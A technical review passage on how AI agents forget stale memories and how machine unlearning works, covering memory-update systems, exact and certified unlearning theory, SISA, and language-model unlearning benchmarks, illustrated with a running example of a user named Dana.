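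The condition is slightly too strict on memory because it assumes that the agent would otherwise have got the affected tasks right. A stale record can't spoil a task that the agent would have failed anyway. If the rule is equally likely to mislead the agent on tasks it would have got right and tasks it would have failed, it lowers success by 0.85 × 0.30, or 25.5 percentage points, to 59.5%. Memory is still slightly harmful in this example.

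In TEPA's tests with changing tools, a fixed program chose the action without a language model, so the scores measure how quickly the update rule reacts to conflicts but not how a model would treat the records. The benchmark's schema also supplied the keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of them, TEPA's score fell to 0.777. Text from real conversations doesn't come with keys, and a key for Dana's employer wouldn't cover the train rule, which depends on her job but has a different subject.

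When the data stated each new fact outright, simple overwriting did as well as TEPA. On a benchmark of questions about single facts, with a language model giving the answers, both scored 0.890, compared with 0.583 for keeping everything. Counts are useful when the agent has to infer a change from failed actions, but it doesn't need them when Dana says that she has moved to York.

Keeping everything beat TEPA on two harder versions of the benchmark, although these used at most 100 questions. It scored 0.080 against TEPA's 0.040 when questions combined several facts, and 0.350 against 0.000 when the history was very long. Zhou and colleagues used changing user preferences to test a version of TEPA that checks new records before using them. Over all phases combined, it had no detectable advantage over an agent with no memory.

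### Keeping a record without using it

Dana may still ask where she worked in the spring, so a system that has revoked the Harrow Pike record needs a way to restore it. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes RD-Forget, a system that decides what to forget separately for each question. It keeps every source record and builds a small temporary view of the memory for each answer.

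A language model first reads the history along with the question. It extracts relevant facts and sorts them into slots, each defined by a subject, a relation and a scope. If two facts belong in the same slot, the system marks the older one as superseded and links it to its replacement. Superseded facts are available only when the question is about the past. The system then fits the chosen facts into at most 2,048 tokens and passes them to the model that answers.

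Slots also protect old facts that are still needed. In Li and Li's example, Mira leaves Acme for Beryl, and an older record says that Beryl is in Lyon. A rule that favoured recent records might drop that location. RD-Forget removes only the fact that Mira works at Acme, because Beryl's location belongs to a different slot. It can therefore still work out that Mira now works in Lyon.

Li and Li tested the system with GPT-5.6-Luna on 78 questions about updated knowledge, 86 about a long conversation and 100 that required combining facts. They compared it with versions that each lacked one part and with ACE, an existing method that keeps and updates a set of notes.

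| System | Knowledge updates | Conversation | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Forget | 93.59% | 91.86% | 74.00% |
| Without forgetting | 60.26% | 68.60% | 51.00% |
| Extraction without seeing the question | 82.05% | 77.91% | 56.00% |
| ACE | 83.33% | 67.44% | 51.00% |

The system got 73 of the 78 knowledge-update questions right with forgetting and 47 without it. Both versions kept the whole archive, so deletion can't explain the difference. This result seriously challenges the view that agents must delete old facts to stay accurate. The software has no sound basis for deleting a fact unless it can tell that the fact is stale, and in that case it can hide the fact instead.

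However, the 33-point drop probably overstates the benefit of forgetting. The reduced version still searched for superseded facts, then presented them as current. It scored well below ACE, which does not search for old values, on the same questions. RD-Forget's lead of about 10 points over ACE may be closer to the practical benefit, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

Finding the right records was also easier than it would be after months of use. The knowledge-update questions came with the relevant conversations already selected, and the software received labels for some types of question. The 2,048-token limit applies only to the view used for the answer, not to the growing archive or the text that the first model reads to build the view. An agent with a very large archive would have to search it before extracting anything, and similar records would compete again in that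 search, as Barman and colleagues describe.

RD-Forget doesn't erase anything either. In December, the conversation about Harrow Pike is still in the archive, and the system is designed to retrieve it when it is needed to answer a question.

### Faulty rules that come back

Mistaken lessons are harder to deal with than changed facts, because the agent may keep producing evidence for them. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software service, API X, that times out several times because of a temporary limit. The agent concludes that the service has failed and writes a rule to avoid it. It never tries the service again, so it never finds out that it works.

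Deleting the rule may not help for long, because by then the agent has stored dozens of runs in which it completed tasks without API X. When it next looks for patterns in its past work, it may infer that tasks of this kind should use something else. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The agent records the actions it took under a faulty rule, then draws a new rule from those records that repeats the fault. EHRAgent's mistakes spread when it copied stored runs, but this kind of error can return even if the agent never sees the original rule again.

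A faulty rule re-enters memory this way only if the agent draws on runs made under a faulty rule, the new rule is also faulty, and the system stores it. If the chances of these steps are 40%, 50% and 80%, each conditional on the earlier steps, the combined chance is 16% each time the agent looks for new rules. An operator can block the process at any step, for example by excluding affected runs or checking new rules before storing them.

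Wang and colleagues' method, Anti-Persistence, stores what the agent did and how each task turned out, but never the rules it infers. Before a new task, the software retrieves similar past runs and chooses one of four ways to use them. It can show the runs as they are, extract patterns of successful action, write a higher-level strategy, or write warnings based on failures. It chooses based on how well each option worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for extra model calls and a bonus for options it has rarely tried. After the task, it discards the guidance and adds the new run to memory.

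The team tested this on ALFWorld's household chores, an online shopping simulation called WebShop, and ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. On each benchmark, three models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with their memories frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence solved 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for storing only past runs, 49.0% for storing only rules, and 49.3% for storing both. Adding rules to the stored runs lowered the average. Anti-Persistence also used slightly fewer model calls than storing only runs, about 9.3 per task against 9.5.

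It had the best score in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B. On household chores, an older method called Reflexion, which stores written reflections on failed attempts, scored 98.0% against 97.3%. On science experiments, storing both runs and rules scored 56.3% against 54.1%. Neither lead is large compared with the variation between repeated trials.

The most direct test of discarding used the same method with and without storage of the guidance:

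| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding helped every time, and far more with the weaker model. This may be because weaker models write worse rules, or because guidance written for one task often doesn't suit the next.

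The evidence that errors reproduce is much weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as faulty if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules inferred from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But the agent may retrieve some rules on harder tasks, which would produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes and acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish cause. A convincing test would be to plant a faulty rule, delete it after a few rounds, and check whether it then appeared more often than in an agent that had never held it.

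Another of the paper's experiments suggests that discarding all rules is wasteful if an operator can check them reliably. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed about five more tasks with correct rules and about one fewer with wrong ones. On the shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 vet new rules before storage raised the rules-only memory's score from 38.7% to 46.0%. However, adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%, so vetted rules can still interfere with guidance written for the current task.

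WikiTrace keeps all its lessons and performs well, which seems to suggest the opposite. But Lee and colleagues froze its memory before testing it, so a faulty lesson could not affect the runs that produced later lessons. Both systems also keep the original runs for the agent to consult.

With Anti-Persistence, mistaken guidance can still affect later guidance. If the guidance for today's task wrongly includes an instruction to avoid API X, the agent will avoid it, and the software will store that run. Next week's guidance may draw on the stored run and include the same instruction. Wang and colleagues recognise this, and note that their guarantee covers only the storage and direct reuse of rules. The stored runs also take up more and more space, and they contain whatever personal information the agent handled.

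Breaking the remaining loop takes new evidence, which means that the agent must sometimes try the thing it has learned to avoid. Liao and colleagues encourage this by storing several explanations with a probability for each, such as "API X is down" and "API X is limiting requests". When an observation supports an explanation, its probability rises from $p$ to

$$p' = 1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),$$

up to a maximum of 0.99, where $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence. If an observation supports a rival explanation instead, the system lowers $p$ to 0.25. The agent sees all the retrieved explanations with their probabilities, so it has a reason to try the service again. Liao and colleagues report the best average results among the methods they compared, on both long conversations and household chores.

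The formula treats each observation as independent evidence, but repeated timeouts usually aren't independent. Five timeouts with a strength of 0.4 raise the probability that the service is down from 0.5 to 0.96, even if all five happened during the same ten-minute outage.

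## Theory of unlearning: guarantees and their cost in memory

Theorists judge erasure by whether the system ends up as it would have been if the data had never arrived. The experiments so far measured how well an agent works after it forgets, which is a poor test of the erasure Dana wants in December.

### Exact and certified unlearning

Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant trained a model on a set of conversations $D$, and some of them, $U$, are hers. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $\bar A$ the unlearning procedure. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, count unlearning as successful only if its results have the same distribution as the results of training without her data:

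$$\Pr[\bar A(A(D),U)\in E]=\Pr[A(D\setminus U)\in E]$$

for every set $E$ of possible models. This is exact unlearning.

The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two runs on the same conversations produce different models because they start from different weights and process the text in a different order. Two different sets of conversations can also produce the same model. So nobody can tell from one set of weights whether unlearning was exact, because exactness is a property of the procedure. Retraining from scratch without Dana's conversations is always exact, but it often takes too much computation to repeat for every request.

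Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small difference between the two distributions, provided that there is a proved limit on it:

$$\Pr[\bar A(A(D),U)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus U)\in E]+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. When $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the company unlearned Dana's data or never had them, and who then studies the model, can become at most 52.5% sure of either. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which Guo and colleagues used in several experiments, the limit is 73%. The $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and they set it at 0.0001.

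The new weights can be close to the retrained ones and still contain traces of the deleted data. For example, a model might have one weight for each employer, which stays at zero unless the training data mention that firm. Shrinking the weight for Harrow Pike from 0.8 to 0.001 makes the model nearly match the retrained one, but any nonzero weight shows that the firm was in the data. Guo and colleagues give a similar example, and their method uses random noise to hide such traces.

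Training with differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the model, so it provides certified removal of one record without a removal step. However, it usually reduces accuracy substantially. Bourtoule and colleagues also object that the record keeps some influence unless $\varepsilon$ is zero, and that a model trained with $\varepsilon$ at zero couldn't learn anything.

### Deleting from a plain store

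Exact unlearning is trivial for some systems. A nearest-neighbour classifier answers a query by looking up the closest stored examples. Guo and colleagues point out that deleting an example therefore leaves the same classifier as never having stored it. An agent's external memory works in much the same way if it holds only raw, independent records.

Even a store of independent records can retain traces of deleted records in its layout. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) describes a server that keeps files next to each other on disk. After a deletion, the gap may reveal the size of the missing file and, if each user's files are stored together, whose it was. Similarly, if records are numbered consecutively, a jump from 1041 to 1043 shows that the agent deleted one. A history-independent data structure avoids this because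 its layout depends only on its current contents, regardless of the order in which records were added and deleted.

Garg and colleagues define deletion by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a user gives data to a company and later asks the company to delete the data. In the ideal world, she never contacts the company. Deletion succeeds if the joint distribution of the company's memory and everything outsiders have seen is nearly the same in both worlds. Dana's December message asking her agent to forget Harrow Pike would not exist in the ideal world, so a log that keeps the message fails the test.

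The definition covers derived data, which makes it stricter than the GDPR as Garg and colleagues read it. A company that hasn't tracked where it used each person's data can hardly comply. The definition also forbids passing the data to anyone else. This is a serious obstacle for an agent that books trains, because it can't erase the booking site's record that someone travelled to Leeds. Garg and colleagues describe a variant for companies that share data but make reasonable efforts to forward deletion requests.

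Godin and Lamontagne (2022) argue in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* that this definition combines deletion with privacy, because it requires that no outsider be able to tell the data ever existed. If Dana's colleagues saw an entry in a shared calendar before she deleted it, the calendar violates the definition however thoroughly it removes the entry. They propose a definition that drops the privacy requirement and that history-independent data structures satisfy. This version better describes what an operator can do about its own storage.

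### SISA: retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting each record's influence to one model. The operator randomly divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each without sharing information between models, and combines the models' answers to each query by vote. When someone asks for their record to be deleted, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held it.

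With one million records in 20 equal shards, each shard has 50,000 records, so one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. If the operator collects $K$ random requests and handles them together, the expected number of records to retrain on is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)-K,$$

where $N$ is the number of records and $S$ the number of shards.

| Requests in the batch | Shards affected, on average | Share of data to retrain on |
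|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Twenty requests handled together affect about 13 of the 20 shards, because some requests fall in the same shard. With 60 requests, or three per shard, retraining only the affected shards saves hardly any work compared with a single full retraining. Handling the 20 requests one at a time would mean retraining on about a million records in total, which is as many as in one full retraining but far fewer than in 20.

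Dividing each shard into slices reduces retraining a little further. The operator trains each shard's model in stages, saving a copy before adding each new slice. If Dana's record is in slice 30 of 50, retraining can start from the copy saved after slice 29, and the operator must delete the later copies because her data influenced them. For a single deletion request at a random position, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. With 50 slices in each of 20 shards, the operator has to store 1,000 saved models.

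With these settings, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The share of images with the right label among the model's top five fell by about 19 points, because a model trained on a twentieth of the data sees too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data made the loss much smaller, but the guarantee covers only the data added afterwards. A large language model would face the same trade-off, and every answer would require running all 20 copies.

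*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that avoids retraining after most deletion requests. The method adds enough noise during training that removing any one record changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $\rho$. In most cases, the existing model could just as well have come from the smaller dataset, so the method can keep it without breaking the exact guarantee. It retrains for only about a fraction $\rho$ of requests, so 1,000 deletions at a $\rho$ of 0.05 would require about 50 retrainings. The guarantee also covers the information stored for future deletions. However, the noise reduces accuracy, and the operator must keep intermediate versions of the model and a history of which records training used at each step.

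### Certified removal and its assumptions

Guo and colleagues' method doesn't retrain at all unless it has to. It works for models with a convex loss, which means that the training error forms a bowl as the weights vary. With the penalty on large weights that they add, the bowl has a single lowest point, and training finds it. Removing a record changes the shape of the bowl slightly. The method estimates the new lowest point from the slope and curvature at the old one:

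$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Here $w^*$ is the old weights, $\Delta$ is the removed record's contribution to the slope, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss on the remaining records. This is called a Newton step.

For example, a model with a single parameter $w$, fitted to the records 4, 6 and 11 by minimising the sum of $\frac12(w-x)^2$, has its optimum at their average, $w^*=7$. To remove the 11, $\Delta$ is $7-11=-4$ and $H$ is 2, because each of the two remaining records contributes 1. The step gives $7-4/2=5$, the average of 4 and 6. This result is exact because the loss is quadratic.

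For most other convex losses, the step lands slightly off the lowest point, and the direction of the error can reveal something about the removed record. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random linear term to the loss during the original training, so an operator can't use the method on a model trained without that term. In a test with a million images of scenes, preparing the model for removal lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The model then supported more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, and each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation that retraining takes.

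These guarantees don't carry over to large neural networks. A network's loss has many low points, and removing a record could change which one training reaches. The curvature at the current weights gives no information about a low point elsewhere, and training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, so a Newton step could move the wrong way. Size is another problem, since the curvature matrix for a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries. Guo and colleagues state that their method doesn't support non-convex losses.

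*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how adding a constant to the curvature in every direction keeps the Newton step stable on a non-convex surface. By itself, though, this doesn't identify the low point that retraining would have found. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that even for convex models, removing a single record takes at least two Newton steps to preserve accuracy when the model has very many weights for the amount of data.

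A practical compromise is to freeze a large network and train only a linear layer on top of it. If Dana's conversations affected only that layer, the operator can certify their removal. If they were also used to train the network, the operator can't certify it unless that training was differentially private, in which case the two values of $\varepsilon$ add up. Methods for changing the weights of a whole language model generally come with no proof of removal, so researchers have to test them by experiment.

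### Long streams of requests

An agent that runs for months will receive many deletion requests. In Guo and colleagues' method, each removal leaves a small error, and in the worst case the errors add up. The noise chosen at the start can hide errors only up to a limit, so the software keeps a running total and retrains when the total exceeds that limit. If each removal's worst-case error were 1% of the limit, the 101st removal would trigger retraining. Batching saves work in SISA, but here it increases the worst-case error. The software calculates the curvature only once per batch, so the error bound grows with the square of the batch size, and removing ten records together can use as much of the limit as removing 100 separately.

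Other methods keep the error steady over a stream of any length. A survey also called *Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes one by Neel and colleagues, which updates a secret internal model after each request and publishes a copy with added noise. The guarantee applies to the published copy, and anyone who obtained the secret model would have a version without that noise.

People also choose their requests in response to what a model does. Dana might ask for deletion because the assistant mentioned Harrow Pike to one of her new colleagues. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) call such requests adaptive and show in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that SISA's guarantee fails for them.

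SISA assigns records to shards at random only once. Suppose the published predictions let people work out which records are in the first shard, and everyone with a record there asks for deletion. The operator is left with one empty shard and 19 shards of 50,000 records. Full retraining would have spread the remaining 950,000 records across all 20 shards, with 47,500 in each. The two results are easy to tell apart, even though the operator followed SISA's procedure correctly. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated less extreme versions of this failure on three standard image datasets.

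One remedy is to make the published outputs differentially private with respect to the random choices made in training, such as which shard each example goes to. Deletion requests based on those outputs then reveal little about the choices, so a guarantee for requests made without seeing the outputs also holds, in slightly weaker form, for adaptive requests, which depend on them. In experiments, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to defeat the attacks tested.

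Deterministic methods and those that draw their noise after each request don't need this remedy. Gupta and colleagues include Guo's method in this group. That seems doubtful, because Guo's method draws its noise during training and doesn't renew it with each removal. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes requesters more precisely by how many earlier published models they have seen.

One person's deletion can also affect another's privacy, and a guarantee for the people who asked for deletion doesn't protect others. In an example from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a company processes a batch of requests and publishes its final model, which then reproduces personal information about someone named Bob. Bob would then want to request deletion, but he has no further chance to do so.

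### Keeping data in order to forget

Most of these methods need extra memory. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) lists what earlier methods store: saved versions of the model, large collections of models, detailed statistics about training, or at least all the remaining data. An operator that keeps everyone's conversations so it can later remove one person's may hold far more personal data than the model needs.

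To remove a record from an average, a method must store the number of records as well as the average itself. The average of 4, 6 and 11 is 7, and removing the 11 should give 5. The average of 4, 6, 7 and 11 is also 7, but removing the 11 should give 5.67.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies procedures that receive only the trained model and the records to forget. One example is a threshold learner, which labels values negative below some point and positive above it, and reports the smallest positive value it has seen. An agent might learn this way from customers' orders how much people must spend to get free delivery. It would report £31 whether the qualifying orders were £31, £32 and £60 or £31, £45 and £60. If the customer who spent £31 asks for deletion, the correct answer becomes £32 in the first case and £45 in the second, but no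 procedure can determine which from the number 31 alone.

The amount of missing information can be large. Let $n$ be the number of records, $N$ the number of possible values, and $m$ the most records that anyone may ask to delete, with $n$ at least $2m$. Radić and colleagues construct datasets for which the ordinary threshold carries only $\log(N/n)$ bits of information about the data, while a model that supports forget-only unlearning must carry on the order of

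$$m\log\frac{N}{n}$$

bits. With 1,000 records, 1,024,000 possible values and deletions of up to 500 records, that is about 5,000 bits instead of 10. Approximation doesn't help much. By their more detailed formula, a procedure that may produce the wrong threshold 10% of the time still needs about 4,270 bits.

An agent's external memory can have the same problem. Suppose an agent stores "Dana prefers window seats" after three bookings, then discards the bookings to save space. If Dana later asks it to forget one booking, it can't check whether the other two still support the preference. It can delete the whole preference, but that removes more than she asked for. An agent that condenses its records to stay within a memory cap may therefore lose the information it needs to delete precisely.

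The theorem still allows forget-only unlearning for some models. A model that memorised its whole training set could support it, and large language models do memorise some of their data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether any procedure could use that memorised information for certified unlearning.

An operator can also store information outside the model, but that still takes up space. Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, count everything it keeps. They study a simpler task than training, which is to say whether the remaining records are consistent with any rule of a given kind. For thresholds, two records are enough as long as data only arrive: the largest negative value and the smallest positive one. Once people can delete any number of records, the required memory grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. More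 generally, central storage needs on the order of

$$\min(n,\mathfrak e)$$

bits, where the eluder dimension $\mathfrak e$ measures how long a sequence of examples can keep providing new information about the rule. This can be enormous even for rules that are easy to learn from a few examples.

Limiting the number of deletions makes the problem much easier. Suppose the rule is a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions and at most one record will be deleted. If no such boundary fits the data, there are at most $d+2$ records whose deletion alone would make one fit, so the operator needs to remember only those. But the memory needed for $k$ deletions grows roughly as $d^k$, which soon becomes impractical as $k$ increases.

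The required memory also depends on the learner. Ghazi and colleagues found a scheme for thresholds that needs little central memory. This is consistent with the other results because the learners have different tasks. Ghazi and colleagues' learner may choose any threshold that fits the data, while Radić and colleagues' must report the smallest positive value. The scheme also assumes that some threshold fits, which is what the learner in Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' task must determine. Designers who expect deletion requests can therefore save memory by choosing a learner suited to deletion.

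### Storing the information elsewhere

Ghazi and colleagues mainly propose having users keep part of the information. When the operator trains a model, it gives each contributor a small "ticket", which they must return with any deletion request.

In the delivery example, suppose there are eight qualifying orders. The ticket for order 5 contains the smallest amount among orders 1 to 4, the amount of order 6, and the smallest amount among orders 7 and 8. If customer 5 asks for deletion, the operator takes the smallest of these three numbers, which is the right threshold for the remaining orders. The scheme arranges the orders in a binary tree, so with a million orders each ticket needs only about 20 numbers. If several customers ask for deletion together, their tickets jointly contain enough information to find the new threshold.

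Together, the tickets take up more space than the orders, but no one party has to store much. The scheme works when the software can combine summaries of separate groups into a summary of the whole, which is possible for thresholds but not for every rule. The published version handles one round of training and one round of deletion. The tickets also contain other people's data (customer 5 holds the exact amount of order 6), so they would need the encryption that Ghazi and colleagues mention. Some customers would also lose their tickets.

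Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, change the definition of unlearning instead. The usual definition compares the system after a deletion with one trained on all the remaining data, including records that the original system never used or has since discarded. They consider this too strict, since an attacker who breaks into the system can find only what it stores. Their definition compares everything the system stores after a deletion with what it would store after training on $S'\setminus U$, where $S'$ is a subset of the original data and $U$ is the set of deleted records. $S'$ has to represent the original data and can't depend on who later asks for deletion.

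Suppose the operator trains on a random 1,000 of its million conversations and discards the rest. If one of the 1,000 is Dana's, the operator retrains on the other 999; otherwise, it has nothing to change. This doesn't meet the usual definition of unlearning, because full retraining would have drawn a fresh sample of 1,000. Lu and colleagues accept it because neither the model nor the stored data reveals anything about the removed conversation. Under their definition, they give the first exact unlearning method for linear classifiers that needs memory growing more slowly than the dataset.

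This approach suits an agent with bounded memory unusually well, because storing less makes later deletion easier. The definition is also stricter than the usual one because it covers stored data as well as the model. But it assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the system's random choices, so adaptive requests remain a problem. The approach would also fail if the agent had used discarded conversations to write summaries that it kept.

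### What a guarantee covers

An unlearning guarantee concerns the influence of particular data on a particular model. Suppose the operator performs exact unlearning by retraining its model from scratch without any of Dana's conversations. If the training data still includes a conversation in which a former colleague mentioned "Dana from our Leeds office at Harrow Pike", the new model may still reveal where she worked. The guarantee holds, but Dana hasn't got what she wanted. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that facts in a language model may come from unknown records, so a list of data to forget can easily be incomplete.

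Xu and colleagues point out that removing something from a model doesn't show that it is also gone from search indexes, caches or an agent's memory. If the train rule survives in any of these, the next round of training on the agent's logs could put it back into the weights.

The operator also cannot recall outputs that it has already released. The booking site still has its records, and anyone who downloaded an earlier version of the model still has Dana's data in it. Finally, these theorems assume that an honest operator runs the procedure correctly. Garg and colleagues observe that no general method can prove deletion to a user, since a dishonest company could always have kept a secret copy.

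## Experiments on unlearning in language models

Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant fine-tuned its model, training it a little further on users' conversations, including hers. Certified methods don't cover large language models, so the usual alternative to retraining is approximate unlearning, which trains the model a little more to counteract what it learned, without a proof that this worked.

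### Four methods

Ordinary training lowers a loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the training text. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. The loss can grow without limit, so the method has no natural stopping point and soon damages the rest of the model's knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used gradient ascent to make a model forget a set of BBC articles. The model's score on questions about those articles fell from 63.9 to 0, but its score on articles it was supposed to remember also fell, from 55.2 to 0.

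Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its loss as

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares $p$ with its value before unlearning, $p_0$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

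This loss can't fall below zero, so the push weakens as the model forgets. With $\beta$ set at 1, the push is as strong as gradient ascent at the start, but only 2% as strong once $p$ has fallen to 1% of $p_0$. Researchers usually add a retain term to this loss too.

Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the vectors that the model computes internally as it reads. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, write its forgetting loss as

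$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - c\,u\rVert^2.$$

The vectors for positions in the forget set are $z_1,\dots,z_m$, each of length $d$, $u$ is a random direction, and $c$ is a scale. Training pushes all the forget-set vectors towards the same meaningless point, while a second term keeps the vectors for retained text where they were.

### One answer and the fact behind it

Making one answer unlikely doesn't necessarily remove the fact. Say that someone asks the fine-tuned model where Dana worked in the spring, and gradient ascent targets only the first of these wordings:

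| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "She worked at Harrow Pike" | 60% | 1% |
| "Harrow Pike, in Leeds" | 25% | 62% |
| Anything else | 15% | 37% |

If the other answers keep their relative proportions, the second wording becomes the most likely answer, and the chance that the model names the firm falls only from 85% to 63%. In practice, training against one wording also affects similar ones, so the drop would probably be larger, but the objective doesn't require a larger drop.

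The model may also be able to deduce an unlearned fact from others it still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with family relationships, where removing one fact can require unlearning more than ten. None of the four methods tested could remove 80% of the necessary facts while keeping 80% accuracy on the rest.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

TOFU is one of the three main benchmarks in this research. It has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can also train a second model without any data on the forgotten ones and use it as the standard for successful forgetting.

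TOFU measures forget quality by comparing the two models. It computes a "truth ratio" for each question, which reflects how strongly a model favours correct answers over wrong ones, and runs a statistical test on the two sets of ratios (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025, *Unlearning Imperative*). A high p-value counts as good forgetting, but it means only that the test found no difference, which can also happen when there are too few questions to detect one.

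MUSE uses real text from BBC articles and the Harry Potter novels. It checks whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so the target after unlearning is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

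Evaluations using all three benchmarks also test retained ability, because a model that outputs nonsense would appear to have forgotten the target material. TOFU combines nine scores on the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general facts. MUSE includes questions about text that the model should still know, and studies that use WMDP usually add MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

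### The best methods in 2026

Shkabrii and colleagues compared their method, PINT, with six older ones across eight settings, trying about 2,400 configurations. PINT trains the model so that, on the forget set, its internal vector for the text so far is statistically independent of the next word. Averaged over the settings, PINT scored 0.95, where 1 means reaching the forgetting target with no loss of ability, and no other method averaged above 0.90. On a model with 70 billion parameters, PINT cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while the MMLU score fell by 0.2 points.

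In one setting, which resembles Dana's request, the researchers taught a model the occupation and university subject of 1,024 invented people, then had it forget the occupations of 256 of them. Both RMU and PINT reduced accuracy on those occupations to near chance. RMU also reduced accuracy on the same people's university subjects from 99% to 19%, whereas PINT kept it at 97%. A company that used RMU to make a model forget Dana's employer might therefore lose her seat preference as well.

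Facts reported in the news were harder to remove. With every method tested on MUSE's news articles, the model lost at least a third of the ability it was meant to keep before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a model retrained without them.

A model that has unlearned well can still confidently make up answers. One TOFU author's parents are a florist and a game developer. When asked about them, the model treated with PINT said they were an actor and a professor of literature. This counts as success because the retrained model also made up an answer. Such an answer would still be a nuisance if Dana's accountant asked where she had worked and the assistant named a firm that doesn't exist.

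Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues surveyed work up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) and found no family of methods that matched retraining. They argue that the standard benchmarks mostly detect whether a model has stopped expressing something. Shkabrii and colleagues tested PINT, which came after the survey, by looking inside the model. They used simple classifiers to predict forgotten words from its internal vectors, and the classifiers recovered fewer words after PINT than after any other method they tested.

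### Recovery after further training

A model that gives a wrong answer may have lost the fact or may only have stopped stating it. Deeb and Roger define removal strictly, for facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the fact is gone when

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

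This means that the new weights carry no information about which answer was true.

Deeb and Roger estimated how much of the unlearned information remains in a model's weights, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large model. They trained Llama 3 8B to forget a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. Because the facts are unrelated, relearning the 628 can't teach the model the other 157, so any recovery on those must come from information still in the weights. When the facts had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, accuracy on the 157 returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining.

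That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model had scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. After correcting for guessing, the model would still have recovered about 81% of its knowledge.

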